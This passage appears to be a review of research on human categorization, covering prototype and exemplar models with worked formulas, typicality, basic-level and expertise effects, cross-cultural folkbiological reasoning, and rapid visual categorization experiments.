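Suppose that items differ on measurable dimensions such as size and brightness. The prototype of category A, written p(A), has the average value of A's members on each dimension. Let s(i, j) be the similarity of items i and j, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. With two categories, a prototype model gives the probability that a person puts item i in A as

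P(A|i) = s(i, p(A)) / [s(i, p(A)) + s(i, p(B))].

The exemplar model replaces each prototype with all the stored members of the category:

P(A|i) = Σ s(i, a) / [Σ s(i, a) + Σ s(i, b)],

where a runs over the members of A and b over those of B.

Medin and Schaffer calculated the similarity of two items by multiplying together numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature on which the items differ. If the number is 0.3 for each, one difference gives a similarity of 0.3 and two give 0.09. A single important difference can therefore outweigh many resemblances. A mannequin looks like a person in most ways, but people don't count it as one because it is not alive.

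In the 1980s Robert Nosofsky extended the model to continuous dimensions:

s(i, j) = exp(−c · d(i, j)), with d(i, j) = Σ w(m) · |x(i, m) − x(j, m)|.

Here x(i, m) is the value of item i on dimension m, and w(m) is the attention a person gives to that dimension. The sensitivity c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. For features with only two values, the formula gives Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule, since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials.

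The prototype and exemplar models can disagree even when items vary on a single dimension. Suppose category A has members at 1 and 9, category B has members at 5 and 7, and similarity is exp(−distance). The prototypes are then 5 for A and 6 for B. An item at 5 has a similarity of 1 to A's prototype and 0.37 to B's, so the prototype model gives A a probability of 1/1.37, or 0.73. In the exemplar model, the same item is four units from each member of A, for a total similarity of 0.04. Its total similarity to the members of B is 1.14, because it matches one exactly and is two units from the other, so the exemplar model gives A a probability of 0.03.

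| Item | Prototype model, probability of A | Exemplar model, probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (new) | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 5 (a member of B) | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 9 (a member of A) | 0.27 | 0.87 |

Changing c doesn't make the models agree about the item at 5. But A is an unusual category, because none of its members are near its average. When members cluster around their average, as most chairs presumably do, an item close to the prototype is also close to many members, so the two models make similar predictions.

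The exemplar model can produce typicality effects for the same reason. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores the idea that people judge an item's typicality by its summed similarity to the stored members of its category. A robin would be more typical than a penguin because it resembles more of the birds a person remembers. Family-resemblance scores would then predict typicality even if nobody had stored a summary of the category.

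### Nine cards

To separate the models, Medin and Schaffer needed an item that was further from the prototype than another but closer to individual members. They used cards showing geometric shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number, with two possible values for each. Each card appears in the table as four digits, so 1110 and 1010 differ only in form. The table also shows the average number of errors people made on each card while learning.

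| Category A | Errors | Category B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 4.9 | 1100 | 5.5 |
| 1010 | 3.3 | 0110 | 5.2 |
| 1011 | 3.2 | 0001 | 3.9 |
| 1101 | 4.8 | 0000 | 3.1 |
| 0111 | 4.5 | | |

The prototype of each category combines its most common values, which gives 1111 for A and 0000 for B. Card 1110 shares three features with A's prototype and 1010 shares two, so a prototype model predicts that 1110 will be easier to learn, or equally easy if people ignore form. The exemplar model usually predicts that 1010 will be easier, because it is one feature away from two other A cards and from no B card, while 1110 is one feature away from one A card and two B cards. If each differing feature multiplies similarity by 0.2, the exemplar model predicts a 92% chance of classifying 1010 correctly and a 76% chance for 1110.

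The 32 participants went through the cards up to 16 times and made significantly fewer errors on 1010. The exemplar model's ranking of all nine cards by difficulty correlated at 0.99 with the observed ranking. The correlation was 0.81 for the best version of a broad class of models that add up evidence from separate features, a class that includes prototype models.

Other parts of the data separated the models less clearly. In the test after learning, people classified 1010 correctly 88% of the time and 1110 78% of the time, but their ratings of the two cards did not differ significantly. Both kinds of model fitted the results of that test about equally well. When Medin and Schaffer repeated the design with schematic faces, the difference in errors was reliable only among the 14 of 32 people who mastered the task, all of whom were faster on 1010.

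The exemplar model also explained the older evidence for prototypes. Nobody saw the prototype, 1111, during training, but people put it in A 94% of the time, and the model predicted 93%. Medin and Schaffer treated forgetting as making all items more similar to one another. This lowers accuracy more for old items than for an unseen prototype, because people can no longer match an old item as reliably to their memory of it. Good performance on an unseen prototype, even after a delay, is therefore not enough to show that people have stored one.

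### Early and late in learning

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, objected that exemplar models owed much of their success to small, poorly separated categories and to tests at the end of long training. People can memorise nine cards they see repeatedly more easily than all the chairs in the world. Smith and Minda taught students two categories of seven nonsense words each, built from prototypes such as "gafuzi" and "wysero", and fitted the models to each student's answers at successive stages of training.

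In one version of the task, each category contained its prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception with five letters from the opposite prototype. An exception in the "gafuzi" category might be "wysezo". The other version had no exceptions, and every word shared at least four letters with its prototype. Smith and Minda ran each version twice. The prototype model fitted better over the first 168 trials in three of the four runs, and the models did about equally well in the fourth. When training continued to 560 trials, the exemplar model fitted better by the end. The table shows the average squared error summed over the words. Lower numbers mean a better fit, but only numbers in the same row are comparable.

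| Categories | Trials | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven six-letter words, one an exception | First 168 of 560 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| The same | Last 168 of 560 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Four four-letter words, poorly separated, with exceptions | Last 168 of 560 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

The exceptions explain the early difference. For more than 200 trials, students kept putting them in the wrong category, even though the computer corrected them every time and they were already doing well on the prototypes. The exemplar model could match the students' accuracy on the prototypes or on the exceptions, but not both. With settings that fitted the prototypes, its accuracy on the exceptions was 44 percentage points too high, and with settings that fitted the exceptions, its accuracy on the prototypes was 19 points too low. The students later learned the exceptions, and the prototype model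 could not account for that learning.

With the small, poorly separated categories, the prototype model had no advantage at any stage. Smith and Minda concluded that people often begin with something like a prototype and come to rely on remembered items as those items become familiar. This shift also depends on the categories, so neither model describes all category learning.

In 2002, Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied that the exemplar model in this comparison lacked a parameter for how consistently people choose the better-supported category. The fuller version is

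P(A|i) = (Σ s(i, a))^γ / [(Σ s(i, a))^γ + (Σ s(i, b))^γ].

If γ is greater than 1, people choose the better-supported category more often than the first formula predicts. Adding γ makes no difference to a prototype model with exponential similarity, because raising exp(−c·d) to the power γ is the same as multiplying c by γ.

Suppose each mismatched letter multiplies similarity by 0.7. For categories structured like the ones with exceptions, the original exemplar formula gives accuracies of about 0.74 for the prototype and 0.40 for the exception. With γ = 3, these become 0.96 and 0.23, the pattern the simpler model could not produce.

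The reply shows that early learning does not rule out exemplars, but it also makes the models harder to tell apart. When similarity falls this slowly with distance, every stored member contributes to an item's summed similarity, which depends mostly on the item's average distance from all of them. A model that stores only exemplars then behaves much like one that stores an average, so a better fit alone is weak evidence about what is in memory.

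### Rocks

A more direct test is to alter an item people remember. Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, taught people ten categories of igneous rock, such as granite and obsidian, from nine photographs each. They chose conditions that should favour prototypes, with fairly large natural categories and a second test after a week. The tests included new photographs and training photographs that had been rotated, cropped and made lighter or darker. Both kinds were about equally far from the category averages, so a prototype model predicts about the same accuracy for both.

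The 58 people who completed both sessions classified the edited rocks more accurately than the ordinary new ones, though not in every category. The exemplar model also fitted the individual answers better than the prototype model did. Nosofsky and colleagues compared the models using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. On the first day, the exemplar model scored 39,952 and the prototype model 45,304. Adding rote memory for some training rocks improved the prototype model's score to 41,090, but remembering one photograph by rote would not help someone classify an edited version. The models ranked in the same order a week later.

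However, the exemplar model underestimated accuracy on the ordinary new rocks. Nosofsky and colleagues suspected that they had not measured some of the features people used. Earlier, in 2019, Ruairidh Battleday, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths found that prototype models did as well as exemplar models or better on everyday photographs, using features taken from image-classifying networks. The experimenters in the rock study knew every example their participants had learned from, but no one has such a record of the cats and chairs a person has seen over a lifetime.

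People may also use both prototypes and remembered examples. Bowman et al., in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, scanned people's brains while they learned to categorise items that varied on eight dimensions. The prototype model predicted activity in one set of regions, and the exemplar model predicted activity in another. These findings, together with the behavioural results, make it hard to defend a general claim that people store only averages or only examples.

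### Why a category hangs together

Prototype and exemplar models both start from a list of features, but Murphy and Medin objected that similarity cannot explain where the list comes from. A plum and a lawnmower share any number of properties. Both weigh less than ten tonnes, neither existed ten million years ago, and both can be dropped. People ignore these properties because they explain nothing about fruit or tools. Murphy and Medin used "theory" to mean knowledge about causes and purposes that makes some features relevant and connects them with one another.

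Such knowledge can place something in a category that it does not resemble. In their example, a party guest jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, and others conclude that he is drunk. Jumping into pools fully clothed is probably not a stored feature of drunk people, and the others could conclude this without ever having seen anyone else do it. They classify him as drunk because drunkenness would explain his behaviour.

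In 1989, Lance Rips tested whether people judge similarity and category membership differently. He asked them about a round object whose size was halfway between the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza they could imagine. One group said it was more similar to a quarter, but another group thought it was more likely to be a pizza, since pizzas can vary in size and quarters can't. When Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the study in 1994, they found this split only when people had to talk through their reasoning. So knowledge can override similarity, but people may not consult it when they answer quickly.

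The theory-based view also explains some typicality effects differently. The Pope meets the definition of "bachelor", an unmarried man, yet he seems a poor example. The linguists Charles Fillmore and George Lakoff explained this by saying that the word assumes a society in which men are expected to marry at about a certain age, an expectation that doesn't apply to the Pope. Comparing features might also show him to be a poor example, but one would first have to know that celibacy mattered.

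The view's weakness is that it has no equation like those of the other two. It predicts that knowledge matters, but seldom how much or in which cases. People's theories also often lack detail. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people greatly overestimated how well they understood zips and flush toilets until they had to explain them. This favours the compromise that Corter and Gluck's reviewer suggested, in which theories select the features and similarity on those features determines category membership.

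In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Edouard Machery describes the study of concepts as "in an odd state of disarray". His solution, in the 2009 book that the précis summarises, was to treat prototypes, exemplars and theories as different bodies of knowledge about the same category and to give up the general term "concept". One can accept that these are different bodies of knowledge and still keep the term, since psychologists may want a word for everything a person knows about chairs.

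### Odd numbers and disputed members

All these accounts try to explain typicality, but whether typicality is related to category membership is a separate question. A rug may be a worse example of furniture than a chair without being furniture to a lesser degree. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested whether typicality implies degree of membership, using categories that have definitions: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. They repeated two of Rosch's experiments with these categories and with sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable.

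People gave graded ratings to all eight categories, rating 3 a better odd number than 447, for example. In both kinds of category, they were also quicker to confirm that good examples belonged. In a third experiment, new participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They judged categories such as odd number to be well defined but still gave graded ratings.

Graded ratings and faster responses to typical members are therefore not enough to show that membership is graded or that a category lacks a definition. Armstrong and colleagues outlined an account in which concepts have a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for quick identification. The core of "grandmother" is being a parent's mother, while grey hair helps people identify one quickly. Typicality effects would come from the identification procedure. Armstrong and colleagues also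 doubted that lists of features could describe most concepts, so they were not simply reviving the classical view.

The experiment leaves open whether "fruit" or "furniture" has a core of this kind. No one has produced a rule for furniture comparable to the one for odd numbers. Even when a rule exists, people may not apply it uniformly. Gary Lupyan reported in 2013 that some educated adults misclassified numbers such as 798 as odd, although they knew how to tell odd from even. Similarity may therefore still influence how people categorise when a definition settles the correct answer.

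Disagreement about borderline cases makes it less likely that everyday words have hidden definitions. The students in Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg's 1978 study who changed their minds about bookends between sessions were also unsure whether a stroke is a disease and whether a pumpkin is a fruit. Students with sharp but different definitions would disagree with one another, but they would be less likely to change their own answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg also found that people agreed almost completely about the membership of many items that differed in typicality, so typicality and membership cannot be the same scale.

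James Hampton replied by connecting the two through a threshold. In this account people judge how similar an item is to the prototype, and count it as a member if the similarity is high enough. One simple way to write the idea is

P(member) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − θ))),

where t is typicality from 0 to 1, θ is the threshold and k is the sharpness of the boundary. With a threshold of 0.4 and k = 20, items with typicalities of 0.9 and 0.7 both have a membership probability of more than 0.99. An item at 0.4 has a probability of 0.5. People would thus agree about chairs and lamps, whose typicality differs, and waver over bookends, particularly if the threshold shifts a little from day to day.

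This answers the charge that a prototype theory must make a lamp only partly furniture. It also explains the inconsistency, which a fixed definition does not. But it handles whales badly, because a whale looks more like a typical fish than an eel does, and educated adults still deny that it is a fish. They must sometimes give one piece of knowledge more weight than all the visible similarities. Medin and Schaffer's multiplication allows for that, but it does not explain which feature should get so much weight.

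### Pet fish

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised a different problem in 1981. People understand phrases they have never heard before, and a theory of concepts should explain how the meaning of a phrase depends on its parts. Osherson and Smith examined the idea that typicality is a degree of membership, combined by the rules of fuzzy set theory, a branch of mathematics in which things can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. The usual rule for combinations is

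membership in "A and B" = the smaller of membership in A and membership in B.

A guppy is a poor example of a pet and of a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. Suppose it scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish. The rule takes the lower score, so it gives the guppy only 0.3 as a pet fish. Whatever the scores, the rule gives the wrong result if the guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of either a pet or a fish. It also gives the wrong result for contradictions. If something is an apple to degree 0.5 and not an apple to degree 0.5, the rule makes it "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.5, when the answer should be 0.

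Hampton replied that the rule is at fault and that people form a new, composite prototype. They merge the attributes of pets and fish, drop those that conflict, and keep those that are essential to either. A fish must live in water, so a pet fish loses the warm fur of a typical pet. A guppy fits the composite better than it fits either original prototype. Hampton also found in 1988 that people's combinations do not follow the logic of sets. Many people counted chess among "sports which are games" after denying that it was a sport, an error that a theory obeying the rules of logic would not predict.

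Composite prototypes still depend on knowledge that the prototypes of the separate words do not contain. Pet fish live in bowls, which is typical of neither pets nor fish, and people know this from having seen them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from such cases that people cannot build the meanings of phrases from prototypes, because the prototype of a phrase does not follow from those of its words. *Concepts and Categorization* gives the invented phrase "trout flashlight", which presumably means a flashlight for catching trout, not one with a picture of a trout on it. Neither word's prototype includes that relation, so a listener has to work it out from knowledge about fishing and flashlights. This fits the theory-based view better than the fuzzy-set rule.

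### Camping equipment and coffee breaks

In the early 1980s Lawrence Barsalou found prototype effects in categories that people had almost certainly not stored in advance. He called them ad hoc categories because people make them up for a purpose, such as "ways to escape being killed by the mafia". People can still say which members are better examples. A tent and bug spray are both good things to take camping but share few features, so family resemblance explains these judgements poorly. Barsalou argued that people judge such members by how close they come to an ideal, the property that would best serve the goal. Unlike a prototype, which is average, an ideal is often extreme. The ideal food for a diet, for example, has no calories.

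Goals and situations also affect ordinary categories. Dieciuc and Folstein describe a 1983 experiment by Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben on the typicality of drinks. For an office worker's mid-morning break, the order from most to least typical was coffee, tea, milk. For a truck driver having a doughnut at a truck stop, it was coffee, milk, tea. Similarity to the best example doesn't explain the second order, since tea is more like coffee than milk is. In 1984, Barsalou and Daniel Sewell asked people to rate items from other people's points of view. Those who imagined being hippies rated vegetarian dinners as typical and meat dinners as atypical, and they agreed closely with one another. Their agreement may come from a shared stereotype, so the study shows that the raters' judgements were flexible, but not how hippies themselves would have answered.

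Events outside the laboratory can have the same effect. Laura Novick found that people rated aeroplanes as more typical vehicles in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The ratings had returned to normal about four and a half months later, which suggests that aeroplanes had temporarily come to mind more easily.

In a 2006 study by Hampton, Danièle Dubois and Wenchi Yeh, however, people classified items for either a technical or a practical purpose, and for most categories ordinary typicality ratings predicted their decisions about equally well under both instructions. The exceptions involved concrete settings. For example, people who imagined arranging a department store were less likely to call a television furniture, because it belonged with the electrical goods. Dieciuc and Folstein conclude that long-term memory holds a fairly stable structure, based on which features occur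 together, and that people draw on different parts of it depending on the task. This fits both sets of results, but it will remain hard to test until someone can predict which situations will change the typicality order.

Typicality ratings therefore depend on context even when no situation is stated, because each person has to supply one. In Yeh and Barsalou's 2006 study, people also listed the features of categories. On average, only 40% of one person's features appeared on another's list. When people repeated the task two weeks later, 67% of their own features recurred. Hampton, in *Concepts in Human Adults*, accepts such variation and defines the shared concept of a cat as the information that most competent speakers would give. On that definition, norms like Rosch's describe a population, and an individual can differ from them without misunderstanding the word.

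This changes what counts as matching human judgement. If any two people's ratings correlate at r on average, one person's ratings should correlate at about √r with the average of a large group. In Yeh and Barsalou's study r was 0.45, which gives 0.67. A set of ratings that correlated at 0.8 with the norms would therefore agree with the average better than a typical person does, even if it contained none of the variation between people. With a stated situation, they found an r of 0.70, which gives 0.84, so a score of 0.8 would be slightly worse than a typical person's.

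## 1984 to the 2000s: experts, unusual members and other cultures

Typicality also affects the level at which people recognise an object. They confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that it is a robin, but the order reverses for a penguin. In 1984 Pierre Jolicoeur, Mark Gluck and Stephen Kosslyn reported that people categorise unusual members of a basic category, such as racing cars, faster at the subordinate level. A year later Murphy and Hiram Brownell found the same when people checked a name against a picture.

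Jolicoeur's group used the term "entry point", also called the entry level, for the level at which a person first recognises a particular object. The entry level depends on the individual object and the person seeing it, while the basic level is part of a taxonomy. "Bird" is basic for American students because of what birds in general have in common, and one unusual bird doesn't change that. The two levels are the same for typical members, so experiments with ordinary chairs and hammers cannot distinguish them.

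Murphy and Brownell explained the reversal by informativeness and distinctiveness, which Murphy also used to explain the basic level. Robins look much like other small birds. Penguins look unlike most other birds, which makes them distinctive but also harder to recognise as birds.

The SLIP model of Gosselin and Schyns can illustrate this with invented feature counts. Suppose a robin has six noticeable features, of which one shows that it is an animal, four that it is a bird and one that it is a robin. The model then takes an average of 1.20 attempts to confirm "bird" and 1.71 to confirm "robin". If only one of a penguin's six features shows that it is a bird and four show that it is a penguin, the model takes 1.71 attempts to confirm "bird" and 1.20 to confirm "penguin".

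### Dog experts and bird experts

If distinctiveness determines the entry level, people who learn to tell robins from sparrows should start to recognise even typical birds as robins or sparrows. Rosch and colleagues' only evidence was their aircraft mechanic. For *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) recruited 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts for each experiment, all from local clubs and with at least ten years' experience. No one was an expert on both animals, so each person could be tested as an expert on one and a novice on the other. This ruled out the possibility that experts differed from novices just because they were quicker or more talkative.

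In the first experiment, participants had two minutes per name to list attributes of animals, of dogs and birds, and of specific kinds such as collies and robins. An attribute counted as new only if the same person had not already listed it for a broader category. In the last experiment, participants saw a name and, two and a half seconds later, a picture, and judged whether they matched. The false names came from the same level as the true ones, so a picture of a robin might follow "crow", "dog" or "plant". This corrected a weakness of the 1976 experiment, which never required participants to tell a chair from a table.

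Each attribute figure in the table is the sum of the averages for behaviours, parts, and sizes or colours. The times are how long participants took to accept a correct name.

| Group and animals | New attributes, basic name | New attributes, specific name | "Animal" | Basic name | Specific name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 7.7 | 7.8 | 753 ms | 630 ms | 608 ms |
| Bird experts, birds | 8.0 | 8.0 | 704 ms | 616 ms | 635 ms |
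| Dog experts, birds | 8.2 | 5.9 | 826 ms | 737 ms | 824 ms |
| Bird experts, dogs | 8.8 | 5.6 | 665 ms | 638 ms | 731 ms |

In their own field, experts listed as many new attributes for a breed or species as for "dog" or "bird", and they accepted the specific and general names about equally fast. Outside their field, they took about 90 milliseconds longer to accept the specific name. About three-quarters of the attributes that people listed for specific kinds applied to only one of the four kinds, so the attributes the experts added helped distinguish one kind from another.

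Experts added different kinds of features depending on their hobby. Bird experts listed an average of 5.1 behaviours per bird species, such as where it lives and how it feeds, while dog experts listed 3.2. Dog experts knew little more than bird experts about how dog breeds behave, but they listed more of the breeds' parts.

Two details of the timing experiment made the specific names easier for participants. They saw a list of all 16 kinds in advance, and judges had chosen false names whose animals looked as different as possible from the one in the picture. Novices and experts both had this help, so it cannot explain the gap between them. But experts might have been slower with the specific names if they had had to distinguish similar animals, such as a retriever and a setter.

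More features can explain the tie between the levels, but not the experts' speed. Suppose an expert in the invented example learns three more features that identify a robin. SLIP then takes 1.38 attempts for both "robin" and "bird". This makes the expert slower than a novice at confirming "bird", whereas the real bird experts were slightly faster with "bird" than with "dog".

In another experiment, participants named 86 pictures, including four dogs and four birds, as quickly as they could. Bird experts used the specific name for 74% of the birds, while dog experts used it for 40% of the dogs. For the animals they knew less about, the experts gave the specific name 21% of the time. These percentages are rough because each group gave only 48 answers in its own field.

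Whether the basic level had moved depends on how one defines it. If it is the level people recognise fastest, the experts had two, because they had become as fast with specific names as with basic ones, without becoming slower with the basic ones. Tanaka and Taylor rejected this description. Rosch and colleagues had defined the basic level as the most inclusive one at which members share movements and a recognisable shape, and dogs look alike even to someone who knows every breed. Tanaka and Taylor concluded that expertise makes the subordinate level more accessible without moving the basic level. They did not repeat the movement or shape experiments with experts, but the overlap of two outlines does not depend on the viewer's expertise.

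In 1997, Kathy Johnson and Carolyn Mervis compared people with different levels of expertise in songbirds. The more people knew, the further down the taxonomy the advantages of the basic level extended. For the most advanced birdwatchers, these advantages extended to categories more specific than "sparrow" or "warbler", though "bird" also remained easy to use. Expertise seems to gradually add levels that have the advantages of the basic level.

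Proffitt (1997), in *Expertise Effects on the Biological Basic Level*, tested tree experts, birdwatchers and undergraduates on the 1976 task of detecting a briefly shown picture after being given a category name. The results for non-biological categories largely matched those of 1976, but for living things no level met the criteria for a basic level, so the task favoured neither "tree" nor "maple". The one-page report gives no figures for how close either came to meeting them.

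### Inferences about unknown properties

The woodpecker experiment showed that American students confidently extend a new property up to the generic level ("oak", "robin") but not to "tree" or "bird", which were the basic level according to their attribute lists. The Itzaj Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest of Petén in Guatemala, do the same.

*Does rank have its privilege?* (Coley, Medin and Atran, 1997) found this pattern in 15 Itzaj aged 54 to 80 and in groups of 30 American students. *Generic Species and Basic Levels* (Atran, Estin and colleagues, 1997) then tested every step in the taxonomy with 12 Itzaj and 21 young people from Michigan. The Itzaj might be told that all red-headed black vultures, all black vultures or all vultures were susceptible to an invented disease, then asked whether all, some or no members of a broader category, such as birds, would be susceptible too.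 The Michigan group answered similar questions about diseases, enzymes and proteins.

Whether the broader category lay above the generic level accounted for 37% of the variation in the Itzaj answers and 20% in the Michigan ones. The category people reasoned from hardly mattered. For example, the Itzaj were no more willing to generalise to all birds from vultures than from red-headed black vultures. This counts against a 1990 model by Daniel Osherson and colleagues, which predicts that confidence falls step by step as the two categories get further apart.

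The two groups did differ in smaller ways that fit their experience. When the Michigan group learned that a specific kind of fish had a property, 39% of their answers extended it to all fish and only 4% to all animals. The Itzaj showed no general difference of this kind, but they made finer distinctions among trees, which they tend for a living. Fish were an exception, as the Itzaj readily extended a disease to all fish, probably because they believe water carries disease well. So what people know about how diseases spread can affect the result.

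In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) explained the students' two levels by distinguishing knowledge from expectation. People need knowledge to list attributes, but they can guess about an enzyme from expectation alone. Knowledge and expectation may favour the same level for the Itzaj, but Coley and colleagues acknowledged that they were presuming this, because they had not given the Itzaj Rosch's tasks.

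Later experiments compared knowledge and inference. In *Knowledge, expectations, and inductive reasoning within conceptual hierarchies* (2004), five-year-olds, eight-year-olds and adults listed features of categories such as plant, tree, oak and desert oak, and rated inferences about them. The number of features tended to rise most at "tree", while the strength of inferences tended to rise most at "oak". In another experiment, adults' inferences about living things could be predicted from their beliefs about how alike a category's members are, but not from the features they knew. With artefacts, both the beliefs and the known features predicted inferences, and the levels favoured by the two tasks were closer together.

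The names may create some of these expectations. "Red oak" contains the word "oak", so even someone who has never seen one can tell that it is a kind of oak, whereas "oak" does not contain "tree". In the Michigan study, the researchers listed the meadowlark as a kind of lark, which it isn't, as a reviewer later pointed out. They doubted that the students knew this, since students in a separate experiment could identify most local birds only as "bird". Anyone who extended a property from meadowlarks to larks would have been relying on the word. Coley, Medin and Atran ran an experiment in which the names no longer gave this kind of clue, but they still concluded that language helped create the students' expectations.

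### Structure in nature or in the mind

The agreement between such different groups revived the question of where the privileged level comes from. Berlin held that categories such as oaks and robins are so distinct in nature that people everywhere notice them, and he called them "beacons on the landscape of biological reality". Atran, as Medin and Waxman note, attributed the agreement to the human mind. Janet Dougherty had proposed in 1978 that the basic level varies with familiarity and moves up the taxonomy as people lose touch with nature.

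Evidence about names supports Dougherty. Tanaka and Taylor cite her report that Tzeltal speakers identify common plants at the level of "oak", and Brian Stross's finding that Tzeltal children learn names at this level before more general ones. But the Michigan students were only slightly readier than the Itzaj to reason at the level of "tree". If familiarity determined every preference, the students should have made their most confident general inferences at that level.

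Berlin's account does not easily explain the same students' results. If they form categories from the similarities they see, they should reason best at the level where they see most in common. Atran and colleagues pointed out that a model based on similarity can produce a sharp drop in confidence above "oak" or above "tree", depending on how similar the members are, but it cannot explain why the same people favour one level for attributes and the other for inference. They proposed that people everywhere presume that each generic kind of plant or animal has an essence, a hidden nature that causes its appearance and growth. On this view, a child who sees one picture of an unfamiliar animal can assume that it belongs to a kind whose members share the same inner nature.

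Atran and colleagues argued that experience alone cannot supply this presumption, because no finite number of examples determines how far a learner should generalise. But that is true of all learning, so it does not show that people have a mechanism reserved for biology. Americans know some animals well, and for dogs and chickens the generic level is also Rosch's basic level. They could have learned from these animals that kinds with short names share many hidden properties, and then expected the same of oaks. The different results for artefacts suggest that people treat living things as special, but they may have learned to do so. Rosch had written in 1975 that culture and language provide most of a person's classification system.

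### Knowledge, practice and naming habits

Experts know more attributes than novices, have more practice at telling similar things apart, and spend time with people who use specific names. Each of these differences could lead experts to prefer more specific categories, and comparing existing experts with novices cannot fully separate their effects.

Knowledge of attributes has the best direct support, because the dog and bird experts' attribute lists grew at the same level where their responses became faster. But how people use their knowledge also matters. In one problem, Coley and colleagues asked tree experts whether a disease that affects white pines and weeping willows or one that affects two kinds of birch would probably affect more other kinds of tree. If only similarity counts, the more varied pair, pine and willow, is better evidence of a disease that affects trees in general. Taxonomists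 chose the more varied pair in 86% of such problems, landscapers in 71%, and park maintenance workers in only 27%.

The maintenance workers often reasoned that birches catch diseases easily and grow in many places, so their diseases would have more chances to spread. In similar problems about mammals, Michigan students chose the more varied pair 96% of the time, and the Itzaj 35%. One Itzaj woman thought a disease of rats and mice would spread more readily than one of tapirs and squirrels, because rats and mice live close together, whereas tapirs and squirrels would share a disease only if something like a bat had bitten them. The American maintenance workers reasoned more like the Itzaj than like American taxonomists, so neither culture nor the amount of knowledge explains the pattern.

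Naming habits help to explain why dog experts called 60% of the pictures "dog", even though they recognised a collie as a collie just as fast as they recognised it as a dog. Tanaka and Taylor noted that birdwatching consists largely of identifying species, while dog experts mostly handle, train and breed one or two breeds. Novices also knew specific names that they did not use. When the experimenter asked for specific names afterwards, people failed to give the right one in only 3% of cases. A community's habits can therefore change which name people say without changing which name they can verify fastest, which makes naming a poor measure of recognition.

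Training studies give the clearest evidence that practice has an effect, because the experimenter controls what people learn. Practice at identifying owls or wading birds by species improves novices' ability to tell new birds apart, including species they have never seen, more than practice at identifying only the family does. This holds even when they see the birds equally often, so exposure alone does not explain the difference. However, the test measures whether people can see a difference between two birds, not which name comes to mind first.

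Almost everyone has this kind of practice with faces. In 2001 Tanaka found that people confirm the name of a celebrity in a photograph about as fast as they confirm "human". But this depends on the other faces in the experiment. If they are all similar-looking actresses and female singers, people confirm "human" faster than the name. They take longer to confirm that a photograph shows Britney Spears among these faces than among faces as different as those of Tiger Woods and Oprah Winfrey, even though the photograph and their knowledge of her are the same.

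## Which level comes first? Speed, infancy, brain damage and replication

People can recognise some things, such as familiar faces and objects in their area of expertise, as quickly below the basic level as at it. Researchers have also asked whether recognition can begin above the basic level. According to Tanaka and Taylor, Rosch and her colleagues predicted that people first classify an object at the basic level. On this view, people recognise a dog as a dog and then infer that it is an animal, so they should never recognise it as an animal first.

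### Animals in a flash

In 1996, Simon Thorpe and his colleagues flashed photographs of natural scenes for 20 milliseconds and asked people to respond only if they saw an animal. According to *Rapid gist perception of meaningful real-life scenes*, people were right 94% of the time on average. Their brain activity began to differ between pictures with and without animals about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. That seemed to leave little time for people to recognise the particular kind of animal first, but the experiment did not test how fast they could do that.

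Marc Macé and colleagues made this comparison in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*. They showed each photograph for 26 milliseconds, and people lifted a finger from a button if they saw the target. The target was any animal in some blocks of trials and only birds in others. A second experiment used dogs instead of birds, and each experiment had 18 participants. No one saw a photograph twice, but the same bird and dog photographs were shown to different people in the two tasks. When the target was a bird or a dog, half of the non-target pictures showed other animals, so people could not do the task just by detecting an animal.

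| Photographs | Target | Average response time | Targets detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Any animal | 385 ms | 98.5% |
| Birds | Bird | 434 ms | 97.2% |
| Dogs | Any animal | 377 ms | 96.8% |
| Dogs | Dog | 452 ms | 94.7% |

People looking for dogs or birds almost never responded to a picture without an animal, and at least 90% of their false alarms were to other animals. Those looking for dogs responded to 38.5% of the bears, and those looking for birds often responded to insects and fish. Macé and colleagues concluded that the visual system forms a rough representation of an animal before a more detailed one of a dog or bird.

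In a further experiment, the researchers varied how many of the other pictures showed animals. Fourteen people took 391 milliseconds to detect dogs when none of the other pictures showed animals, 459 when half did and 478 when all did. The same people took 395 milliseconds to detect animals in general. The extra time for "dog" is therefore the time needed to tell dogs from other animals. The "animal" task didn't require such a fine distinction, because none of the other pictures resembled animals as closely as a wolf resembles a dog. People might also have been slower to detect animals if the other pictures had shown stuffed toys and statues.

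Similarity probably doesn't explain the whole effect. *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization* describes a two-choice task that controlled how similar the categories were, and people still did best at the superordinate level. According to *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies*, Wu and colleagues also found that people could look towards the correct superordinate category within 120 milliseconds, when their basic-level choices were still close to chance.

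These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people must recognise something as a dog before they can recognise it as an animal. But they do not show that people had the full category "animal" in mind. Macé and colleagues acknowledged that their participants may have been detecting features such as eyes, mouths and legs.

### Task and timing

The 1976 experiments gave people a different name before each picture. The Toulouse task required no names during a block, and the target stayed the same for up to 96 pictures. Macé and colleagues thought the need for words explained the traditional basic-level advantage. Responses in the older tasks usually took at least 600 milliseconds. By then, people can tell a dog from other animals, and "dog" is the word they use most for it.

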